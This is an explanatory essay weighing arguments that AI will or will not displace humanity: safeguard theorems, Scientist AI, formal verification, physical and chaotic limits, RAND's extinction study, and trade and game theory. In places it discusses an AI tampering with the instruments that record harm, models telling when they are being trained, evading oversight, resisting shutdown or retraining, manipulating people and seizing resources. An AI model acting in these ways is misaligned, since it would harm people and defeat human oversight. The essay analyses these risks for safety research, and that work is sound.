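P(τ | data) = P(τ) × P(data | τ) / (the sum of P(τ′) × P(data | τ′) over all theories τ′)

Let τ* be the true theory, h(τ) the probability that an action causes harm if τ is true, and δ the chance of failure that people will accept. The argument has three steps.

1. *The true theory rarely looks very improbable.* Consider W = 1 / P(τ* | data), which starts at 1 / P(τ*). The true theory generates the data, and from this it follows that W does not rise on average as data arrive. A positive quantity like this has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If W were a share price and the probability were higher, people could expect a profit by buying the share and selling it if it reached that level. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, P(τ* |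 data) never falls below δ × P(τ*).
2. *Keep the credible theories.* Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The combined probability is never more than 1, so every theory with a probability of at least α stays. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), step 1 implies that the true theory stays too.
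3. *Take the worst case.* The true theory is among those kept, so the true risk cannot exceed the highest risk that any of them gives:

h(τ*) ≤ the largest h(τ) among the theories kept

This holds at every moment and for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ overall.

For example, suppose there are four theories, each with a prior probability of 25%, and people accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%, so let it be 1.2%. After some data, the theories stand as follows:

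| Theory | Probability given the data | Risk of harm from the action | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 8% | 2% | Yes |
| C | 1.5% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 0.5% | 90% | No |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 1.15%, so a safeguard that blocked any action with a risk above 5% would allow this one if it used the average. The bound is 30% because theory C is still credible, so a safeguard that used the bound would block the action. Theory D could still be true, but if it is, there is at most a 5% chance that the data would ever lead people to discard it.

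The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had no theory in which lithium-7 contributed to the explosion, so choosing the most pessimistic of their theories would not have helped. The theorem also assumes that someone can calculate the probabilities exactly and that every theory gives a definite probability of harm.

Having many theories makes the rule too cautious. If a million theories are equally probable at first, α must be below one in 20 million to keep the chance of failure within the same 5%. A far-fetched theory that predicts disaster would then stay on the list for a long time and block useful actions. Even a 5% chance of failure is far too high if the harm is the permanent displacement of humanity.

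Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. The simulated player had to choose among 1,024 theories of how the arms paid out. With a very small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. In between, the method did about as well as using the average risk. The theorem's guarantee applies here only to the cautious settings, with α below about one in a thousand.

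The method can also guard against an AI system that might tamper with the instruments that record harm. While the instruments work, the theory that harm itself matters and the theory that only recorded harm matters fit the data equally well. A small enough α keeps both theories on the list. If the theory that harm itself matters counts tampering as harmful, the safeguard can block the first attempt to tamper.

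### Scientist AI

Someone still has to build a predictor that reports these probabilities honestly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) proposed one called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without having goals in it. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop the idea with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

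Current language models learn to imitate human text, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI, the alternative it describes, would learn from data that distinguishes "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so that it learned to explain what people say instead of copying them. Its training would also never reward an answer for its effects on the world. If a forecast of a bank run caused one, for example, the model would not be rewarded for the forecast coming true.

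In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a theorem about this kind of training. They group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Some predictors in each group are dangerous, meaning that they would underestimate harm often enough to let a harmful plan through. The theorem is:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

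R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Suppose a harmful plan needs 100 separate misjudgements, and a random predictor has an even chance of making each one. Only about one predictor in 10³⁰ would make them all. Even if training made such predictors a million times as common, the bound on their share would be about one in 10²⁴.

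These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured C or R for a real system. The inequality follows almost directly from how Bengio and colleagues define the two quantities, so the dispute is about whether both are small. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours harmful effects, and that R is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. The second argument is weaker if the errors have a common cause, since a predictor with one mistaken criterion for harm could make all 100 misjudgements at once.

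Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. They also acknowledge that it measures danger by what the training data support, which may differ from the truth. They specify what the data conversion must achieve but do not supply a finished method for it, and they say that outsiders would find it hard to test whether training ignores consequences.

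LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could easily detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and could learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which is common in training. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained, which would make its behaviour in training a less reliable guide to its behaviour afterwards.

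### The analogy with cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded in 2026. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else, the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They want to do for AI what researchers did for codes. People improvised early codes and patched them whenever someone broke them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security exactly and designed methods that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI has not yet settled the topics of its working groups.

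A typical definition of security uses a game in which an attacker picks two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and has to guess which it is. The code is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance. A proof of security shows how to turn any successful attacker into a fast method for solving a particular mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, so the code is secure if that problem is hard.

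Cryptographic security is a conditional guarantee. A theorem shows that a system is secure if a problem such as factoring is hard, which nobody has proved but people have tested by trying to refute it. This is still a principled basis for security, and a better model for AI safety than an unconditional proof would be. The guarantee also covers every attacker with limited computing power, however clever, so nobody has to foresee the method of attack.

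The analogy with cryptography has other weaknesses. Cryptographers give the legitimate user a secret key and choose a problem that is hard to solve without it. People who oversee a superintelligence have no known equivalent of the key, and nobody has shown that an AI system would have to solve a hard problem to escape control. An assumption that human mathematicians have failed to refute is also less reassuring against a system that is much better at mathematics than they are. Finally, cryptographers agree on what counts as a successful attack, but researchers have no comparable definition of displacement.

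### Proving gets cheaper, specifying does not

When Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023, proofs were a serious bottleneck. Engineers had proved that a small operating-system core called seL4 was correct, but only with what Tegmark and Omohundro called "gargantuan effort". The best automated system they cited could prove 82.6% of a standard collection of theorems that people had already proved.

In 2026 AI helped prove statements that nobody had proved before. 韩 and 新智元 reported that a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that GPT-6 Astra proved a variant of Goldbach's conjecture. Computers checked both proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning.

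There is no agreed way to state the claim that AI will not displace humanity so that it could be proved, and making proofs easier to produce does not provide one. Mathematicians, by contrast, agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, even though no one has proved it.

The British programme Safeguarded AI has changed course partly for this reason. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it in 2024 under Dalrymple to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that the agency cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI for the task because every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and he thought the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway.

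The programme moved that £18 million into general tools for writing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also drops the aim of an international gatekeeper, because agreement on one has become less likely. The programme will end in 2027 and is concentrating first on cybersecurity. A verified firewall for a power grid would make some attacks by AI harder, but it would not limit what a superintelligence could do elsewhere. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier, trust will come to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine with particular care.

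AI can help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could criticise drafts and find cases where two drafts conflict. But people would still have to decide which draft was right, and a system that optimises hard for a slightly wrong specification may find the cases where that specification fails.

Casual displacement is especially hard to specify. Suppose a rule forbids AI systems to injure anyone or take property without consent. AI-run companies could still buy farmland from willing sellers until most people could no longer afford food, and a verifier would be correct to approve every purchase. To prevent this, the specification would have to cover the combined effect of many systems, and people would have to settle the political question of how much land, income or influence they were entitled to keep.

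Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental. Young shows that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves them quickly in every case. Like the undecidability theorems, this is a worst-case result, and developers can look for designs that avoid the hard cases.

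### Outside the proof

Attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were correct, but only for an idealised machine. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification could require a system to stay within those conditions.

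Biology is a more serious problem than new physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. Scientists have no complete set of exact rules for cells, let alone for societies, and even with such rules a verifier would need accurate data about the current state of both. Guarantees are therefore likely to be strongest for software and simple machines, and weakest for the broad effects on people that matter most for displacement.

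Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports formal verification as one approach among several but thinks many papers claim too much for it. This criticism seems right about the claim that proof is the only path to safety, but it is less damaging to narrower proposals. For example, a DNA synthesis machine that provably rejects a list of known pathogens would remove one route to disaster, even if nobody could define harm in general.

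The remaining problem is that a proof about one company's system doesn't constrain its rivals, who may find it cheaper to build without one. Tegmark's talk proposes making it illegal to build AI with human-level general abilities unless the developer can state quantitative safety bounds, much as the law treats new drugs. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on chips that block unproved programs, because they doubt that ordinary regulation can stop people from running freely available models. Every manufacturer of sufficiently powerful chips would have to build them this way, and the older chips that people already own would still run unproved programs.

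## The case that physical limits protect people

A law of physics applies to every machine anyone could build, and nobody has to enforce it. A proof about one company's AI, by contrast, doesn't constrain that company's rivals. If some physical limit kept AI too weak to displace humanity, it would be the best possible support for the claim that displacement will never happen.

A physical limit on AI protects people only if it lies below the level at which AI could displace them. The speed of light limits aircraft, for example, but it doesn't protect anyone from air raids, because bombers can fly far slower than light and still reach their targets. Nobody knows what level of AI could displace humanity, but human-level intelligence is physically possible, since human brains exist. A protective limit would therefore have to lie between the capability of one human brain and the level needed to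 displace humanity, and it would have to hold even for millions of machines working together. The mathematical proofs that AI helped produce in 2026 also count against a ceiling at the human level.

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that fears of an all-powerful AI are misplaced. Part of his argument, according to Georgia Tech's summary of January 2026, is that basic laws of physics limit how big a machine can be and how much it can compute, which would prevent a "super AI". Physical limits surely rule out an AI that could do anything at all. But people displaced the dusky seaside sparrow without being all-powerful, so the argument works only if the limits are much closer to human abilities.

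Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the parts of a very large computer have to wait for one another. This limits a computer's size, but the limit is not close. The fastest nerve signals travel at only about 100 metres per second, or ten centimetres in a millisecond. Light covers about 300 kilometres in the same time.

### The energy cost of a computation

The limit on how much a machine can compute depends on energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces some heat. Before erasure, a memory cell might hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it holds a 0 in either case, so two possible states have become one and the cell is more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics says that total disorder cannot fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum energy for each bit is:

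E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Experimenters confirmed Landauer's bound in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021).

*Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) reports a calculation in which a brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and each receives about one signal per second. If every signal counts as one operation, a brain running on 20 watts uses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, which is about seven million times Landauer's bound for one bit.

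This ratio overstates the room for improvement because it treats each operation as erasing only one bit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a simple calculation on a chip erases about ten. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one loses eight bits, and the steps in between lose a few more. On that assumption, the brain is still about 700,000 times less efficient than the bound allows.

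| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Average computer in use around 2015 (Sandberg) | 4 × 10⁷ |
| AI chip in early 2025 (Davidson and colleagues) | 10¹³ |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ operations per second and 20 watts | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Landauer's bound, at ten erased bits per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The rows count different kinds of operation, so small differences between them mean little. The last row differs so much from the others that the mismatch in what is counted hardly matters.

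Some researchers think the brain is already close to the bound. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that a brain can perform about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and that each one erases 128 bits. Erasing that many bits would take at least 2.4 watts, and the paper estimates that the brain actually uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. Sandberg describes a model at the opposite extreme, in which a nerve cell loses only about one bit each time it fires. A whole brain would then lose about 10¹¹ bits per second, which in theory requires less than a billionth of a watt.

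This disagreement matters less than it may seem, because Landauer's bound limits efficiency, not the total amount of computing. Even if the brain were as efficient as physics allows, an equally efficient data centre using 100 megawatts could do the work of five million brains. The brain had to evolve to be small enough for a person to carry and feed, but engineers don't have that constraint when they build a data centre.

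The physicist Lawrence Krauss argued in 2015 that people need not worry about AI soon because it would take too much energy. He wrote that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of the power humanity was using. Efficiency would have to double about 40 times to match the brain, which would take about 120 years at one doubling every three years. Sandberg replied that efficiency had been doubling about every 1.6 years, which would cut the wait to about 63 years. Sandberg also calculated that 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second on average computers of the time, more than most estimates of what a brain does. At the efficiency that Davidson and colleagues give for chips in 2025, that rate would take about 40 megawatts, 1/250,000 of Krauss's figure.

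Sandberg's more general objection is that AI doesn't have to work the way a brain does. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour, because people perform each step with mental machinery that evolved for other purposes. Brains show that thinking is possible with the amount of energy they use, but it may be possible with less.

Practical limits on chips are much nearer than Landauer's limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the energy for a 16-bit calculation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) and the energy to fetch a single bit from memory at about 5,000. Faster arithmetic therefore helps little if a chip spends most of its energy moving data. The hardware researcher Tim Dettmers, quoted in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), complains that people who discuss superintelligence treat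 it as a philosophical thought experiment and forget that "computation is physical". According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), the company's Dan Fu replied that developers greatly underuse the chips they already have.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that today's kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient before new technology is needed. Their own rough guess is that better software could add a factor of about 10¹³. They have little confidence in these figures. But anyone who relies on a hardware limit for protection needs a reason to think that the limit will take effect before AI becomes dangerous, and that neither better software nor more chips will make up for it.

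### Prediction and pinball

Chaos sets another kind of limit, which applies however much computing power a machine has. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so quickly that nobody can predict its behaviour for long. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through the simple example of a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks.

Suppose two balls travel along parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart, and hit a disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, they bounce off in slightly different directions, at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. When they have travelled a distance L to the next disk, the gap between them has grown to at least (2L/R) × d. With disks of radius 2 cm that are 5 cm apart, the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce:

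gap after N bounces ≥ 5ᴺ × d

If d is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the gap between the two balls after 12 bounces is at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the centre of the next disk while the other missed it completely. Aiming more precisely than the width of an atom doesn't help, because quantum mechanics then makes the ball's speed more uncertain. So no intelligence can aim the ball well enough at the start to keep it between the disks for more than about 12 bounces.

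This is the kind of principled limit that the optimist wants. It follows from geometry and well-tested physics, and cleverness cannot overcome it. Better information therefore helps only a little. Improving the aim from a millimetre to the width of an atom, a factor of ten million, adds only ten bounces.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the idea that chaos limits prediction to weather and human behavior. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guessing from past records for the same place. Single nerve cells and small networks of them can also behave chaotically. If chaos makes some human decisions unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over a long period. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much the chaos in nerve cells affects what a person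 does.

Chaos counts strongly against one familiar story, in which a superintelligence plans a long chain of events and every person and machine then behaves exactly as it predicted. AI Impacts, the research group that published both pieces, says no intelligence could make such plans work, and that few people's views on AI risk depend on such plans being possible.

A plan can work in a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps whose effects they can predict, to keep it out of the chaotic part of the table as much as possible. A commenter on the forum version, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, adds that someone who can keep intervening needs much less foresight than someone who only watches. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum,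 one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its motion can be chaotic, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that the argument would apply equally to people, who achieve a great deal in a chaotic world. Generals, for example, win wars without being able to predict the weather a month ahead. Chaos would protect humanity only if people had already found nearly everything that anyone can predict or control, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress.

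Casual displacement needs even less foresight. The engineers who flooded the Florida marshes had no plan for the sparrow and did not have to predict its behavior. Chaos can also make AI more dangerous, because it limits what people trying to keep AI safe can predict. A developer who wants to show that a system will have no harmful side effects in ten years has to predict what the system will cause, and the developer's predictions lose accuracy as quickly as the system's.

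### Could AI kill everyone?

People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so perhaps they would survive anything an AI could do. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, tested this idea with an engineer and a mathematician, and he describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

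The team examined three ways an AI might cause human extinction. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. They considered pandemics a plausible threat, although an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move to places that were still habitable, but deliberate changes to the atmosphere could in principle make everywhere uninhabitable.

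Vermeer's team found no physical law that makes extinction impossible, but they found that causing it would be extremely difficult and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team thinks an AI that lacked any of these four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

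Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a similar list of what AI lacks today. It reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. No known law of physics prevents an AI from acquiring these skills or this access.

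Humanity could also be displaced without going extinct. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, enough to revive the species. Humanity would have survived by RAND's standard, but the survivors would be unable to control the systems that had overpowered them.

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The reply adds that an AI in control could take any amount of time to cause extinction and would not be limited to the three methods RAND examined.

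The reply is right that conquerors need not kill most of a population, as the Dutch example shows. The example is less useful as evidence about AI, because the German army had already invaded the country and could back up its threats, and the reply does not show how an AI would acquire the equivalent of an army. Allied armies also ended the occupation within five years, whereas displacement by AI might leave nobody outside its control to reverse it.

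### Machines that still need people

A stronger physical argument starts from the last item on RAND's list, operating without people. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argue in Noema that one species usually wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They think AI can do none of these on its own, because people supply its energy, raw materials and chips, it has no body to hunt with, and people decide how many data centres to build. They argue that a superintelligence would try to preserve people because it would realise that it needed them, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen.

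For an AI to do without people, machines would have to run the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and the logistics that connect them. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each major step would also give people a chance to intervene. Mueller similarly argues that a data centre cannot maintain itself, and that an AI would need robots, a power supply and infrastructure to escape human control.

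This is a good argument against a takeover by today's systems, because a machine that destroyed the people who kept its power stations running would soon stop working. But many companies are trying to change the present economy's dependence on human workers. RAND has warned policymakers that a software update might eventually be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Dependence also protects only the people the machines need. An AI that relied on a million engineers and miners would have no practical reason to preserve the other eight billion people.

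An AI also doesn't have to build a new economy before it can control the existing one. A company's owner rarely knows how to repair its machines, but still decides what they produce. An AI system could direct people in the same way, by paying or persuading them. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that AI could manipulate people into building power stations or using weapons for it. They propose teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, as companies do against fraudulent emails. That might work, but people would then be relying on those defences rather than on physical limits.

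One of their own examples suggests a further problem. To show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, they mention that plants may have helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere. Many of the animals that died were probably more intelligent than plants. The example is a fair objection to the idea that intelligence decides everything, but it is also a case of casual displacement on an enormous scale, by organisms that had no plans, could not hunt and did not know that the animals existed.

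### How much time does friction buy?

Mines and factories also limit how quickly AI could change the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has imagined robot factories that copy themselves and quickly cover the Nevada desert. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* argues that more robots would have to mine and transport the materials, and those robots would need factories too. Making far more of one advanced product requires making more of all its components, so the whole economy would have to grow together. People would also have to approve plans and move goods, which is slow.

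Experiments also take time, and greater intelligence would not shorten a trial that needs to follow patients for five years. A superintelligence would also face gaps in existing measurements, as physicists did when they studied atmospheric ignition without a measured fusion rate.

An AI might still need fewer experiments than people do. Those physicists managed without the missing measurement, and an AI could also learn more from existing data, choose more informative experiments and run many of them at once. None of this would remove the delay, but it makes it hard to estimate the delay from how long people take.

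Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings, using only energy captured on Earth. Production would reach that limit in about 33 years if it doubled every two years, and in a little over eight if it doubled every six months. Physical friction might determine which pace is more realistic, but the limit is the same either way.

These delays make an overnight takeover much less likely, at least if it depends on new factories or scientific discoveries. They could support the claim that displacement is *unlikely this century* only if they added up to more than 70 years, which nobody has shown. They don't support the claim that AI will *never* displace humanity.

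A delay helps if people use it to improve safeguards or agree on rules. It helps less against passive loss of control, because people can hand decisions to AI without any robot factories, and they could hand over more given more time.

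## The case that trade, low cost or moral understanding would protect people

Even if no physical limit stops AI from displacing people, a powerful AI might leave them alone. It might gain more by trading with people than by robbing them, need almost none of its resources to spare them, or be intelligent enough to understand that harming them is wrong. All three arguments concern the goals of AI systems, one of the four layers of protection that Cappelen and colleagues describe. Such an argument is a principled basis for confidence only if it holds even for systems that people can no longer control.

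### Comparative advantage

It can be worth trading with someone who is worse than you at everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because she can earn $500 in the half hour she saves.

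The same reasoning applies to a human and an AI. Suppose there are two goods, A and B, and each worker can make only one of them at a time:

| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The AI is better at making both goods, but it gives up 10 A for every B it makes, while the human gives up only 1. If they trade at 5 A for each B, the human gets 5 A for an hour's work instead of 1, and the AI gets each B for 5 A instead of 10. The human can get up to 10 A an hour, because above that rate the AI would do better to make B itself. The principle of comparative advantage is a theorem that both sides can gain from trade, however productive the AI is, as long as they give up different amounts of A to make each B.

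But the human also has to eat, and growing food takes land. Suppose the land that feeds the human for that hour could instead run another AI, which would make 100 A. An AI could then offer the landowner up to 100 A to rent it, while the human could offer at most 10. The AI would outbid the human, who would starve. The theorem would still be true, because trade would have benefited both sides while the human was alive.

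Comparative advantage therefore protects people only if AI cannot take what they own and their wages or property cover the cost of staying alive. In the example, a human who owned the land could farm it or rent it out for up to 100 A an hour, but only if the AI respected that ownership. A human who owned nothing would depend entirely on wages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), points out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the hay it eats. It also did not stop Europeans from taking Native Americans' land, because trading with them was not necessarily more profitable.

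*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes the different point that for almost any problem, humans are not the most efficient solution. That alone doesn't defeat the argument from trade, because the accountant wasn't the most efficient person to prepare the lawyer's tax return either. It becomes a serious objection only when combined with the fact that keeping people alive takes resources.

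Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this cost matters. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it has plenty of energy but too few chips, controlling repair robots would waste computing time, so it would do better to pay people to maintain its servers. People don't need AI chips to live, so employing them would not use up the chips. If energy is scarce, people and machines compete for it, and the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

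The hopeful case depends on chips staying scarcer than energy, but an AI with spare energy could use it to build more chip factories until energy, land or materials ran short. So although comparative advantage is a law about the gains from trade, it only tends to protect people, and only while their work is worth more than the resources that keep them alive or while someone enforces their property rights.

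### Could law keep the peace?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that people should rely more on sharing laws with AI than on sharing values with it. Retired people usually keep their savings even though younger people could overpower them, partly because robbing them would make everyone's property less secure. AI systems that trade with one another might likewise respect people's property to protect their own. But they could also adopt laws that protect only AI systems, much as European settlers enforced contracts with one another while taking Native American land.

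Salib and Goldstein use game theory to study whether legal rights for AI could prevent a conflict. They treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another, and assume that the two have different goals. An "attack" is any attempt to stop the other side permanently, so people attack if they switch an AI off or retrain it to have new goals. The payoffs, in arbitrary units, are:

| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
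|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have been better off at peace.

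A law against switching off AI would not reliably solve the problem. People could still make the AI work for them, though they would have to treat it less harshly. To make obedience worthwhile, they would have to leave the AI more than the 1,000 units it gets from war. They would also want to keep more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. They can do both with 5,000 units to divide, but not with 3,999.

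Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Neither side could enforce a contract not to destroy the other, because no court would survive to hear the case. But courts could enforce many small contracts, such as one exchanging computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each side gains 3 from every round of trade, and an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy or to copy or improve themselves, because these could suddenly change the balance of power.

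The figures are only illustrative, but the model's structure makes peace look more secure than it is. Contracts make peace a stable outcome, but war remains stable too, because even with contracts a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting.

The result also depends on how much the players care about the future. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of their calculation and suggest that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But suppose a player values each round slightly less than the one before, by a fraction q. An endless series of rounds is then worth:

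3 + 3(1 − q) + 3(1 − q)² + … = 3/q

This is more than 5,000 only if q is below 0.06%. If each round lasts a month, the player must discount a gain a year away by no more than about 0.7%. A more impatient player would prefer a successful attack to any number of rounds of trade. A small chance in each round that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience.

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AI, which cannot be sure of winning a war. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Also, in their model the winner gets a fixed prize, whereas an AI that could make everything it used to buy from people would keep earning after it won.

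There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings suggest that parties that need each other tend towards peace, and such parties might include people and the first human-level AI systems. The findings are much weaker evidence about superintelligence because, unlike the people in these studies, a superintelligence might be able to copy itself or replace its trading partners with machines.

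### The price of sunlight

Another reason for hope is that an AI might give up very little by leaving people alone. The Earth is tiny compared with the solar system, so an AI that wanted as much energy as possible could get almost all of it from elsewhere.

Suppose an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, D, sunlight spreads over a sphere with an area of 4πD². The Earth blocks the light that would pass through a disk with its own radius, r, and an area of πr². The Earth's share of sunlight is therefore:

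πr² / 4πD² = (r / 2D)²

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and its distance from the Sun is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI collecting the Sun's energy could leave a gap in its collectors to let sunlight reach the Earth and lose almost none of that energy.

The hole would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. If the collectors were fixed in place and could not turn aside, the AI would have to leave open a ring as wide as the Earth. The ring would take up r/D of the sphere, or about one part in 23,000. That is more than 90,000 times the area of a moving hole, but still a small share of the total.

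Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, but denies that this gives it a reason to spare them. He compares the AI to the businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The fraction of the Sun's energy that reaches Earth, applied to that sum, would be $77. Despite his wealth, Arnault will not give $77 to everyone who asks. He could easily afford a $77 biscuit, but he would buy one only if he wanted to. Similarly, an AI that cared nothing about people would have no reason to give up even a billionth of its energy for them.

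Commenters objected that Arnault gives millions to charity and would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. They are right about Arnault, but they assume he cares at least a little about the species, and the size of the solar system would not make an AI care about humans.

Some AI systems might be satisfied with a few gigawatts and never try to collect all the sunlight. Yudkowsky argues that companies would regard an unambitious system as a failure and build a more ambitious one. If he is right, the argument that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources has to hold for the most ambitious system anyone builds, or something else has to restrain that system.

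### Would slight concern be enough?

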